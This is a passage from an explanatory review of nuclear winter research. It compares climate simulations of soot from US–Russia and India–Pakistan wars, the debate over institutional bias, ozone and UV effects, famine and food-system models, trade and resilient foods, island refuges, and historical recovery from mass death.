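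The standard modern simulation is by Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*. They assumed that 150 Tg of black carbon entered the air 9 to 13 kilometres above the two countries during one week in May. They reduced this from an earlier estimate of 180 Tg, for 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons on urban areas, to allow for more rain. Their climate model extended to an altitude of 140 kilometres and let soot particles stick together and grow. They compared the results with a 2007 simulation of the same war, which used an older model with particles of fixed size.

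In the newer model, the soot spread across most of the northern hemisphere within a week and reached the southern hemisphere after two weeks. For the first six months, 30 to 40 percent of normal sunlight reached the ground. A year after the war, the global average temperature was 9.5 °C below normal. Summers in the interior of North America and Eurasia were at least 20 °C colder than usual for up to three years. In Iowa, the daily minimum rose above freezing only once in the first two years. Global rainfall fell by as much as 58 percent, and the summer monsoon in southern Asia failed for at least seven years.

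The soot fell to 37 percent of its starting amount in 3.5 years in the newer model and 4.6 years in the older one, because the newer model's particles were larger and sank faster. Sunlight returned to normal after about ten years. The global average temperature was still 0.5 to 1 °C below normal up to 15 years after the war, because the oceans warm slowly and sea ice had spread.

Both models had nearly the same peak cooling, which is good evidence that 150 Tg of soot at that height would cause a severe nuclear winter. The modellers chose that amount as an input, so the agreement does not show that a war would produce it. Coupe and colleagues called the scenario close to the worst case. It requires 4,400 warheads on cities and industry, whereas the United States and Russia now deploy about 3,570 between them, and many of those would be aimed at silos and bases. If soot rises in proportion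 to the number of warheads, 2,000 on cities and industry would produce about 68 Tg. The real figure might be higher, because attackers would probably hit the places with the most fuel first and many actual warheads have yields well above the scenario's 100 kilotons.

### Where it would stay above freezing

Even with 150 Tg of soot, much of the world's land would not freeze in summer. In the second summer, which was the coldest or nearly so, average temperatures were below 0 °C north of a line through northern Texas, Arkansas and Missouri. The growing season, counted as consecutive days without frost, fell below 25 days everywhere in Russia and below 50 in most of eastern Europe. In China, only the southeast stayed above freezing.

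Lowlands near the equator average about 25 °C, so they would still average about 15 °C after a drop equal to the global average of 9.5 °C, and above 10 °C after a drop 1.5 times as large. The southern continents have far more ocean around them, and oceans lose heat slowly. South America, Africa, Australia and New Zealand would therefore keep large areas where the cold alone would not kill people with ordinary shelter. In the simulation, some dry regions, including parts of the Sahara, Australia and South Africa, had more rain than usual, but the wet tropics north of the equator had much less.

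People can also live in very cold places. More than 300,000 people live in Yakutsk in Siberia, where January temperatures average below −35 °C, but the city depends on fuel and on food from elsewhere. It is harder to predict whether survivors in any of these regions could get enough food than whether they could keep warm.

### How high the smoke would rise

The sharpest dispute is over a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) calculated that the smoke would cool the world for years, because modern cities hold a lot of fuel and strong subtropical sunlight would lift the soot very high. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) used a newer model and found that 5 Tg (5 million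 tonnes) of soot would take 8.7 years to fall to 37 percent of its initial amount.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory simulated the fires instead of assuming a height for the smoke. Their fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the 5 Tg of the earlier studies, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removed it. Global temperature changed detectably only in the first five years, and by much less than in the earlier work. When they put 5 Tg directly into the upper troposphere (the top of the layer that contains the weather), their climate model gave cooling similar to the university results. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how strongly a city burns.

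Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied in the same journal in 2019 that the simulated target held too little fuel to represent crowded Indian and Pakistani cities. They also objected that Los Alamos had not made its data and code easily available, so other scientists could not check the calculation. This was still true in early 2026, according to Florian Jehn's submission to a United Nations panel, posted on Existential Crunch as *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. The Los Alamos team published a reply and has called the assumptions of Robock's group too pessimistic. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compared the two sides and traced their disagreement to two inputs, the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

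Wagman and colleagues at Livermore simulated fires with different amounts of fuel. With 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, rain quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not change. With 160 kilograms, and 100 fires like the great urban firestorms of the past burning at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. ZME Science, a news site, gives the cooling from dense cities as 1 to 1.5 °C. This result suggests that Los Alamos and the universities could both be right about the fires they assumed. It is still unclear which kind of fire an attack on a real city would start.

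*Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) raises a different doubt, about how long the soot would stay in the atmosphere. The study simulated 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia in a Canadian climate model, released at the height Coupe and colleagues used. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than one-third in most earlier studies. Only 2 Tg of the 12 and 5.2 Tg of the 24 rose above about 15 kilometres. With 12 Tg, the first summer was slightly warmer than normal worldwide, because soot low in the atmosphere sent heat down to the ground. From the sixth to the fifteenth year, the world was 0.2 °C colder with 12 Tg and 0.6 °C colder with 24.

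| Study | War | Soot | Global cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe and colleagues | US–Russia | 150 Tg, placed at 9–13 km | 9.5 °C after one year |
| Cheung and colleagues | US–Russia | 24 Tg, placed at 9–13 km | 0.6 °C in years 6–15 |
| Cheung and colleagues | US–Russia | 12 Tg, placed at 9–13 km | 0.2 °C in years 6–15 |
| Wagman and colleagues, dense fuel | India–Pakistan | Enough reaches the stratosphere | 1–1.5 °C |
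| Wagman and colleagues, sparse fuel | India–Pakistan | Rained out | None |
| Reisner and colleagues | India–Pakistan | 3.7 Tg, mostly below 12 km | Small |

In simulations, 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia cooled the world less than a few Tg over South Asia, which is odd. The season may explain part of this, because Cheung and colleagues started their war in January, when the north has little sunlight to lift the soot. Their model also represents the stratosphere coarsely and only up to about 50 kilometres, whereas soot in the Coupe simulation rose to 80. The Cheung model became unstable above about 40 Tg, so it cannot test the 150 Tg scenario. A war that sent up a few tens of Tg is quite plausible given the budget above, but existing models do not yet agree on how much it would cool the world.

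### The charge of institutional bias

Ross argues that the results follow the interests of the institutions behind them. University and civilian government scientists have generally found that a nuclear war would cool the world severely, while scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, have generally found smaller effects or stressed the uncertainty. If cooling after a successful first strike would ruin the attacker too, a strategy that depends on being able to strike first makes little sense, and neither do the weapons for it. Ross adds that the weapons laboratories do not work with the university scientists and call them "the nuclear winter community", which implies that only the university scientists have a point of view.

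The same argument can be made against the universities. In the 1980s Livermore scientists, including the physicist Edward Teller, accused Sagan and his allies of using science for political ends. Coupe and colleagues ended their paper by calling for nuclear disarmament. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks, funded their work. Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, told the National Academies committee in 2023 that researchers had to be objective and even-handed because the subject affects national security. Ross answers that being even-handed does not mean preferring moderate estimates. He also accepts that neither side has been politically neutral, and that some criticism of the university work is sound.

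Interests only partly explain the pattern. Livermore found substantial cooling when it assumed dense fuel. The Canadian team, funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against nuclear risks, found less cooling than most people in the field expected. The better reason for caution is that few people have been able to check the work. Los Alamos has not made its code easy to obtain, and much of the university literature comes from a small group and relies on the same simulations.

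### The official reviews

Congress asked the National Academies to settle some of these questions. In its first phase, the committee used classified information about the soot that explosions and fires would release. It then reviewed the published research, but it ran no simulations and did not estimate the cooling from any particular war. It proposed four scenarios for others to model, using 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and assumed that countries would use about half their stockpiles. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, more than are in usable stockpiles today.

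The National Academies concluded that scientists can simulate the climate system fairly well but understand much less about how cities would burn and what the fires would emit. Because the uncertainty accumulates at each step, the committee thought it currently impossible to calculate the precise consequences of a given war. It largely avoided saying which studies were more credible. Its main recommendation was that American agencies organise a comparison in which different models simulate the same wars, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

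This does not prove either side right. The committee accepted that large amounts of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world, and it did not conclude that soot would not reach it. Fallout was outside the committee's scope, so its findings are not evidence about whether radiation would matter.

In October 2026, Toon was due to give the annual Drell Lecture at Stanford. The announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says published estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to the whole population of the Earth. That range covers every possible case, including one in which no weapon explodes, so it is not a margin of error for a large war. The announcement puts deaths from explosions in populated areas in the hundreds of millions, about ten times those from fallout. Cooling and the breakdown of society together might kill ten times as many people as the explosions,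 which would be close to everyone alive. Toon helped to write the 150 Tg study, so this is not a separate estimate.

The announcement also compares the danger with the asteroid that wiped out about three-quarters of known species 66 million years ago. The physics is similar, but simulations of that impact involve tens of thousands of Tg of soot, more than a hundred times the 150 Tg scenario. Neither how much a nuclear war would harm agriculture nor the much smaller chance that it would cause human extinction can be inferred from the fate of the dinosaurs. Toon's complaint about research is easier to check. No American agency had started a programme in response to the National Academies, and there are still only tens of scientific papers on nuclear winter.

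The United Nations is conducting a wider review. The General Assembly set up an independent panel in December 2024, and 21 experts now serve on it, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its subjects include the climate, agriculture, public health and the economy, and it will also cover radiation, unlike the American committee. The last such UN study appeared in 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the new study, and the United States abstained. The panel was still at work in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), and must report to the General Assembly in 2027.

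### Ozone and ultraviolet light

Soot that heats the stratosphere also destroys ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026) found a global ozone loss of about 12 percent for a South Asian war that released 5 Tg of soot. A war between the United States and Russia that released 16 Tg caused about the same loss, so the amount of soot alone does not determine the damage. Organic smoke increased the loss. Other simulations of the 5 Tg war give losses of about 25 percent, or about 40 percent when they include chlorine and bromine from burning city materials.

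*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines ground-level ultraviolet light from existing simulations of the 5 Tg and 150 Tg wars with known rates of sunburn and skin cancer. After the larger war, UV-B, the kind that causes most sunburn, at first fell by about 90 percent because the soot blocked it. By the eighth or ninth year, much of the soot had gone but the ozone had not recovered, and UV-B was about 40 percent above normal. The ultraviolet index, which doctors call extreme above 11, passed 35 in the tropics. In the smaller war, the increase came within the first three years because there was less soot to block the light.

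| War | Change in skin-cancer deaths, first 10–15 years | Change over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg, India–Pakistan | 5,300–9,800 more | 21,200–75,000 more |
| 150 Tg, US–Russia | about 8,500 fewer | about 15,800 fewer |

These figures assume the world population of 2000, with no deaths from war or hunger and no change in how much time people spend outdoors. Even so, they are tiny compared with deaths from other causes. The world had about 72,000 skin-cancer deaths in 2000, so the largest increase in the table is roughly one extra year of such deaths spread over a century. Ultraviolet light could matter more through its effect on plants, since after a large war it would peak just as temperatures and sunlight were recovering. Existential Crunch reports that the extra damage to crops seems confined to the most severe wars.

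## Food models and how many people could be fed

The most quoted forecast of famine after a nuclear war, by Xia and colleagues (2022), is that more than 5 billion people could die if the United States and Russia fought one. They calculated how much food each country could produce in the second year after a war and how many people that food could support. The forecast depends on 150 Tg of soot reaching the stratosphere, which is close to the worst case, and on people changing little about what they grow and eat. Researchers who started from the same crop losses but allowed for trade, rationing and new kinds of food calculated that the world might be able to feed everyone.

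### From soot to calories

Xia and colleagues simulated six wars. Five are between India and Pakistan and put 5 to 47 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. In the sixth and largest, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, producing 150 Tg. Every war begins on 15 May and lasts a week. The researchers used a climate model to estimate temperature, rainfall and sunlight in the following years. The deepest cooling over farmland ranged from 1.5 °C with 5 Tg to 14.8 °C with 150 Tg.

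They put this weather into a crop model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, grown on the land now used for them. With 5 Tg of soot, calories from these crops fell by an average of 7 percent over the first five years. Even that would be the largest drop since United Nations records began in 1961. With 47 Tg the drop reached about 50 percent, and with 150 Tg it reached about 90 percent in the third and fourth years.

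In a separate model of sea fishing, catches fell by less than harvests because the oceans cool slowly. But wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories, so they can't replace much grain.

The rest of the food supply had to be estimated more crudely. Xia and colleagues assumed that all other crops would decline as much as the four they had simulated, and that meat, milk and eggs would decline in proportion to animal feed. They then considered how far people would eat the grain that now goes to animals. Leaving out biofuel, which matters little, their calculation for each country amounts to

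F = (1 − c)(P + sG) + (1 − s)A + M

F is the food available per person. P is the plant food people eat now, and G is the grain they feed to animals. The cold destroys a share c of the harvest, and people take a share s of the animal feed for themselves. Xia and colleagues mostly set s to one half. A is the food from animals that the reduced supply of grass and feed could still produce, and M is sea fish.

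Suppose each person in a country now has 2,300 kilocalories (kcal) a day from plants and 500 from animals, and the animals eat grain worth another 1,000. If the harvest and the food from animals both fall by 20 percent, giving people half of the animals' remaining grain adds a net 200 kcal per person a day. If both fall by 90 percent, the same change adds only 25 kcal, because there is so little grain to divert.

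Xia and colleagues also assumed that all international food trade would stop. They multiplied each country's supply of a food by the ratio of its production to its use. A country that grows 60 tonnes of wheat for every 100 it uses keeps 60 percent of its wheat calories, while one that grows 200 tonnes for every 100 it uses has twice as much as before. Exporters such as France and the United States therefore start with a large surplus.

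### What "more than 5 billion" counts

To estimate how many people could be fed, Xia and colleagues assumed that each country would give 1,911 kcal a day to as many people as possible and nothing to everyone else. On average, that ration lets an underweight person keep working. The table shows how many people would be without food at the end of the second year if half the animal feed went to people. The calculation uses a world population of 6.7 billion, the 2010 total for the countries covered.

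| Soot | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Left without food | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |
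| 150 Tg, no household waste | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.08 billion | 76% |

The figure of "more than 5 billion" comes from the last two rows, which count the people whom the remaining food could not support under these rules. It is not a prediction of how many would starve. Adding the columns for direct deaths and hunger could count some people twice, because the calculation divides the food among the whole pre-war population, including those the weapons had already killed.

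The ban on trade alone causes some of the hunger. With normal harvests and no trade, countries could together feed 94.8 percent of their people, leaving about 350 million without food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg row, where diverting grain from animals to people adds more food than the cold removes.

If the world instead pooled its food and shared it equally, ate all the grain now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot, but not with 150 Tg. In this model, then, people would starve at up to 47 Tg mainly because of how food was distributed.

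Several of the study's simplifications make its results too optimistic. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators and damage from ultraviolet light, and assumes that irrigation water never runs short. Xia and colleagues also did not allow for shortages of fuel or fertiliser. In the 5 Tg case, where a comparison was possible, six other crop models gave larger losses on average. Other simplifications make the results too pessimistic. Farmers in the model never switch to hardier crops or move crops to warmer places, and all stored food is gone by the end of the first year.

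### Which countries could feed themselves

The effect differs greatly between countries. The table shows the change in available calories in the nine nuclear-armed states in the second year compared with 2010, again assuming no trade and half the animal feed going to people.

| Country | 16 Tg | 37 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0% | −5% | −65% |
| Israel | 0% | −4% | −76% |
| Pakistan | +21% | −12% | −84% |
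| United Kingdom | −13% | −51% | −94% |
| France | +33% | +16% | −99% |
| Russia | −56% | −88% | −99% |
| United States | −1% | −60% | −99% |
| China | −41% | −75% | −99.6% |
| North Korea | −89% | −99% | −99.9% |
| World | −6% | −28% | −77% |

These figures reflect only the change in climate and the end of trade. They leave out ruined farms, roads and power stations, which would probably matter more in a country under attack.

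The United States would have about as much food as in 2010 after a war that sent up 16 Tg of soot, and almost none after one that sent up 150 Tg. France's food supply would collapse in a similar way somewhere between 47 and 150 Tg. The amount of soot therefore matters more for these countries than any rationing their governments could do. The middle columns may overstate the food losses from a war between the United States and Russia, since they come from simulations of South Asian wars, and the Canadian climate model described earlier gave much less cooling for 12 to 24 Tg over those two countries.

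Countries in the tropics and the far south do best. After a 65 percent fall, India would still have enough food for more than 400 million people at its 2010 level of supply. Australia is the clearest exception. Without trade, wheat would provide almost half of its calories, and in the simulation Australian spring wheat did as well as now or slightly worse. New Zealand also suffered less than most. Xia and colleagues expected both countries to receive refugees from hungrier places. In most other countries, less than a quarter of the population could survive the second year in the 150 Tg scenario.

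Countries in Africa and the Middle East would face serious food shortages even with much less soot, because they depend on imported grain. Lost harvests in exporting countries would hurt them more than changes in their own weather.

### How the same harvest could save different numbers

Suppose a country of 50 million people has enough food to give 20 million people 1,911 kcal a day until the next harvest. Under the study's rules, the other 30 million would be counted as left without food, but the same food could be divided in many other ways. The calculation of who might live uses Xia and colleagues' estimate that an average person needs about 1,145 kcal a day at rest.

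| How the food is divided | Daily ration | Who could live through the year |
|---|---|---|
| Full rations for as many as possible, none for the rest | 1,911 kcal | 20 million (40%) |
| Short rations for as many as possible, none for the rest | 1,500 kcal | Up to 25 million (51%), thin and unfit for heavy work |
| 10 million people keep today's average supply, and the remainder feeds others at full rations | 2,855 kcal, then 1,911 kcal | 15 million (30%) |
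| Equal shares for everyone | 764 kcal | Possibly nobody, if nobody's share rises |

If food were shared equally, everyone would get well below what the body uses at rest, and all would waste away at about the same time. In practice some people would probably survive, because the old, the ill and small children would die first, leaving more food for the others. If 30 million people died within three months, the remaining food would provide full rations for the 20 million still alive, although many of them would be badly weakened by then. The worst case would be a country that ate normally until its stores ran out, because everyone would then go months without food.

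Xia and colleagues calculated their death toll by assuming that governments, markets or force would concentrate each country's food almost perfectly on the people it could keep alive, with nothing lost to hoarding or spoilage. Their maps of average rations are based on equal shares, and with 150 Tg of soot they show most countries below the resting level. Together, the two calculations imply that, with the same harvest, the number of survivors in a badly hit country could be anywhere from the study's figure down to very few.

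Nobody has a realistic way to choose which 20 million people out of 50 million to feed. In real famines, who eats tends to depend on money, distance from farms and political power. Farmers and soldiers would probably eat first, and a government that fed them first might also secure the next harvest.

### Trade, rationing and foods that need little sunlight

The main challenge to the 5 billion figure comes from Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*. Most of them worked for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that promotes preparations for this kind of famine and also funded the study. They used the same 150 Tg war and crop losses as Xia and colleagues, and disagree with them only about how people would respond.

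The model tracked food month by month for ten years and optimised how it was used. It ran once for each country assuming trade stopped, or once for the whole world assuming it continued. The results give the percentage of people who could have 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month if the others got nothing. Each row adds a measure to the ones above it.

| Measures | No food trade | Food trade continues |
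|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | not given |
| Less waste, and most biofuel crops and animal feed go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Governments save stored food and meat for the coldest years | 37% | not given |
| Animals and biofuel get nothing that people need | 51% | 69% |
| New foods that tolerate cold and dim light | 68% | 109% |

Without trade, between 1.2 billion and 5.2 billion of the world's 7.7 billion people could be fed. More than half of the difference comes from using ordinary food better, which requires no new factories or greenhouses. Trade matters most once the new foods exist, because countries with a surplus can export it. The new foods raise the share of people who could be fed by 40 percentage points with trade and 17 without it.

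Rivers and colleagues called these new sources resilient foods and modelled five of them. Each would have to grow very fast.

| Food | What the calculation requires |
|---|---|
| Potatoes, sugar beet, wheat and rapeseed in the tropics | New planting within two months and changed harvests eight months later, raising output in the coldest year from 11 to 17 percent of normal |
| Seaweed, up to a tenth of people's calories | About 2,100 square kilometres of new farms a day, using some 70,000 tonnes of rope a day |
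| Sugar made from wood and other plant fibre | Conversion of two-thirds of the world's paper mills |
| Protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas | New factories, starting two months after the war |
| Greenhouse crops | 190 million hectares of simple plastic greenhouses, nearly the area of Mexico |

The seaweed requirement shows how demanding the plan is. The world produced about 224 tonnes of suitable rope a day in 2016, and output would have to rise about 300-fold. To show how quickly seaweed farms can spread, Rivers and colleagues cite the South China Sea, where farms grew from almost nothing in 2000 to 15 square kilometres in 2011. The plan would need to add 140 times that area every day.

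Other measures seem easier. Farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands switched quickly from livestock and cash crops to staples in the Second World War, and rationing left some poor Britons better fed than before. But those countries still had normal sunshine, and Britain imported food throughout the war.

*Expansion of Cropland Area During an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenario* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) estimates that clearing shrubland and young forest for crops could meet between 9 and 34 percent of the world's calorie needs within a year. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham and colleagues, 2022) found no life-threatening deficiency in balanced mixtures of resilient foods, as long as people could get enough of each.

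Rivers and colleagues described their percentages as upper bounds on survival. They assumed that banks, currencies, power grids and factories would keep working, and that governments would have spent $30 million to $300 million on research and trials before the war. They also gave the model the length of the cold in advance, which a minister deciding in the first autumn whether to slaughter the cattle would not know.

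### Whether trade could continue

Governments have restricted food exports in far milder crises, such as the rice price rises of 2007 and 2008, the start of the Covid pandemic in 2020, and the aftermath of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Rivers and colleagues accept that bans by a few large exporters could set off bans almost everywhere.

Even without bans, there might be little left to trade. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) took the 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans and cut each country's exports by the percentage its harvest would fall. With 37 Tg of soot, most countries lost at least half their imports, and Australia was the only major wheat exporter left. With 150 Tg, imports stopped almost entirely for most countries. Removing the United States and Russia from the network made little further difference to the amounts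 traded, because the cold had already ended most of their exports.

The method of Jehn and colleagues is optimistic in assuming that countries keep exporting while their own people are hungry, but pessimistic in assuming that they never find new trading partners. Brazil or India, for example, might start selling to countries that now buy from Kansas. Rivers and colleagues' trade scenario instead assumes that food is pooled worldwide. This would require trade largely from the tropics and the southern hemisphere to the north, along routes that barely exist now, and the sellers would often be poorer than the buyers. Countries might still agree to it if they expected something valuable in return, such as seeds, machines or, later on, seaweed.

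### Fertiliser, fuel and power

Losing fertiliser, pesticides and other industrial supplies could also cut harvests, by up to 70 percent according to an estimate cited by Existential Crunch. These losses overlap with those from cold, because a fertiliser shortage cannot further reduce the harvest from a Canadian field that is frozen in July. This fits Jehn and colleagues' finding that cold and the loss of industry together hurt trade less than the sum of their separate effects.

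A fertiliser shortage would matter most in the tropics, because survival would depend on crops grown there. Moving potatoes and wheat to the region would work much better with fertiliser, and Rivers and colleagues assume in their calculation that supplies go there. But many fertiliser factories are in the northern countries most likely to be attacked.

Existential Crunch also reports that frost would break buried water pipes across much of the northern hemisphere, and sea ice might close several large ports. The world has roughly nine months of food in storage, which would help in the first winter but would not last through several bad years without strict rationing.

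### Crops in simulated nuclear winter

All these forecasts rely on crop models that nobody had tested in such dim, cold conditions. Three models broadly agree on the size of the losses. For the 150 Tg war, Xia and colleagues found a loss of about 90 percent. Shi, Montes and colleagues, in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, found a loss of about 80 percent for maize alone, which ultraviolet damage could raise to about 87 percent. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, calculated a loss of 85 percent across six crops. For 47 Tg they calculated 53 percent, also close to Xia's result. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most work in this field uses climate data from the same few simulations.

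According to the same 2025 study, moving crops could double the harvest in the worst years of the 150 Tg war. That would raise it from 15 percent of normal to about 30 percent, which would save a great many lives but still mean widespread famine.

Blouin, Abrams and colleagues published the first laboratory test, *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, in May 2026. They grew wheat, potatoes and canola (a kind of rapeseed) in chambers that imitated the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. One chamber represented a tropical site at 18 to 20 °C, with roughly a tenth of the light of a bright summer noon. Wheat there yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60 percent of the present world average. Results from single pots of canola and potatoes suggested yields comparable to normal.

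In the chamber that represented a temperate site, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, but the canola did not. The researchers could still gather 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes of wheat grain per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from flattened wheat. Wheat in a brighter control chamber stayed upright, which suggests that the lack of light caused the collapse. Existing crop models leave out this kind of failure, so they may overestimate temperate harvests.

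These results are encouraging for growing food in the tropics but discouraging for wheat farther north. The experiment was very small, with six pots of wheat in the tropical trial, three of them short of water, and only one pot each of canola and potatoes. Farms would also face storms, pests and unfamiliar soil. The next useful step would be field trials and tests of more staple crops.

### Islands that could feed themselves

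Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, looked for island nations that could still feed their people in a severe nuclear winter, then compared the candidates on other measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best. Together they have about 35 million people, or 0.4 percent of humanity.

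New Zealand exports most of the food it produces and would have enough even if harvests fell a long way. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, worked out how frost-resistant crops could feed the country without any trade, even with Australia. They also left out the milk powder and frozen meat waiting for export, since these would help only for a while.

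But growing and moving that food depends on goods from abroad. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel, including diesel for tractors, milk tankers and lorries. Boyd and Wilson also found that its energy supply was precarious and that it could not make many essential components. They warned that if these systems failed without preparation, society could break down quickly even with enough food. Research that Existential Crunch cites raises a similar concern about medicines.

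A country could prepare for some of this by growing canola for biodiesel, storing spare parts and planning which farms would get fuel first. These preparations would be cheap compared with what they might save, but they would have to be in place before imports by sea stopped.

Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have a different weakness. They produce far more food than they need, but *No Place to Hide*, a review of how regions might fare in global catastrophes, notes that they lack the infrastructure and manufacturing to sustain an industrial society without trade. Many of their people already live by farming and fishing, so losing industry would harm them less.

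### What food can and cannot say about nations and civilisation

Food models estimate the largest share of a country's people that its own harvest could support, under stated rules about trade and rationing. In the most severe case, a 99 percent fall in the harvest would leave food for about 2 percent of Americans, or about 4 percent of the survivors if the attack had already killed half the population. Only stored grain, imports or resilient foods could raise that share much. With 16 Tg of soot, the harvest could feed enough people that the number of survivors would probably depend mainly on blast, fallout and broken transport.

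The models also cover countries that take no part in the war. Egypt or Nigeria could lose a large share of their people even if no weapons landed there. Rivers and colleagues calculate that hunger would reach Nigeria within six months, before new foods could help, because the harvest comes late in the year and stores are small.

Calorie counts do not show whether civilisation would survive. A country that fed everyone might still lose its power stations and factories for lack of spare parts.

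Food models also assume that civilisation largely survives, which is part of the question. Xia and colleagues assume that each country can distribute its food efficiently in the second year of a famine, and Rivers and colleagues assume that industry can build greenhouses and convert paper mills while finance and government carry on. If industry and government collapsed, the same harvest would feed fewer people, and the hunger would make the collapse worse.

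## Historical evidence on recovery from mass death

Societies have recovered after losing a tenth, a quarter and even half of their people, but none has had to do so after industry failed everywhere at once. History is therefore a fair guide to whether people survive a catastrophe, and a much poorer one to whether a nation could recover from a large nuclear war. The table's figures for the Black Death and the Americas are rough because nobody counted the dead at the time.

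| Case | Share killed | What stayed intact | Help from outside | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 27–40% of those in the city | Main railway, large factories at the city's edge | The rest of Japan | About 10 years to regain its population |
| Japan, Second World War | About 4% | Farms, schools, three-quarters of national wealth | American food, loans and orders | About 10 years to regain pre-war income per head |
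| Germany, Second World War | About 8–10% | Most mines and machines | Allied food, Marshall Plan | Under 10 years in the West |
| Europe, Black Death, 1347–51 | A third to a half | All buildings, tools, animals and fields | None | 150–300 years to regain its population |
| Indigenous Americans after 1492 | Up to 90% over a century or more | Land, which colonists then took | None | Centuries; some peoples never |
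| Tambora eruption, 1815 | Far below 1% of humanity | Nearly everything beyond nearby islands | Grain trade, some relief | 2–3 years |

### Bombed countries that had help

The city of Hiroshima estimates that the atomic bomb had killed about 140,000 of the roughly 350,000 people there by the end of 1945. A medical study that used lower counts of both deaths and population put the share killed at 27 percent. The bomb destroyed or damaged 92 percent of the buildings within the city limits, according to The Cipher Brief, an American security news site. Yet trains ran through the city again two days later, and American investigators thought the large factories on the outskirts could have returned to nearly normal output within a month. Soldiers and people from nearby towns treated the wounded, and a 1949 law gave the city national money for rebuilding.

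Hiroshima and Nagasaki each took about ten years to regain their populations, according to *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026). Many of the new residents had moved in from elsewhere, so these are cases of a country of more than 70 million people repopulating two cities. Jehn doubts that they are a good guide to recovery from a war fought with far more powerful weapons.

Bombing wrecked a much larger share of Germany's homes than of its machines. West German industry had more equipment in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the damage. Japan lost about a quarter of its national wealth and most of its merchant ships but kept its farms and most of its skilled workers. The occupying powers brought in food to prevent famine in both countries, American aid paid for raw materials, and from 1950 the Korean War brought Japan large orders from the US military.

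Belarus lost about a quarter of its people in the Second World War and regained its pre-war population only around 1970, even though it could draw on the rest of the Soviet Union. In government simulations from the 1970s, an attack on American forces and the economy killed 35 to 77 percent of the US population, so national recovery after a large nuclear war would start from a position that no industrial country has been in.

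The United States would also be unable to help as it did after the Second World War. In 1945 it made close to half of the world's manufactured goods, and its factories were undamaged. In a large nuclear war it would be one of the main targets. Brazil or Australia might still have working industry, but they would have less to give and might have hungry people of their own.

### Plague, conquest and cold

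The Black Death killed about as large a share of Europe's population as a nuclear war might kill in an attacked country. Government and farming continued, even though nobody outside could help. In 1351 the English parliament passed a law to hold down wages, which had risen because workers were scarce, and within a few years England and France were fighting again. Plague left barns, ploughs and animals unharmed, and most people grew food close to where they lived, so a village that lost half its people could usually feed the rest. Repeated outbreaks then kept the population low for generations.

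Deaths on that scale did not end a farming society whose physical assets survived. A nuclear war would also destroy buildings and machines, and a modern city can't feed itself even if everyone in it survives.

Indigenous American societies suffered the largest known proportional losses. Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million, and many historians think it had declined by about 90 percent by the early 1600s. Smallpox, measles and other new diseases came in waves, while colonists killed, enslaved and displaced the survivors. The Aztec and Inca states fell within decades. In what is now the United States, the Indigenous population continued to decline until about 1900.

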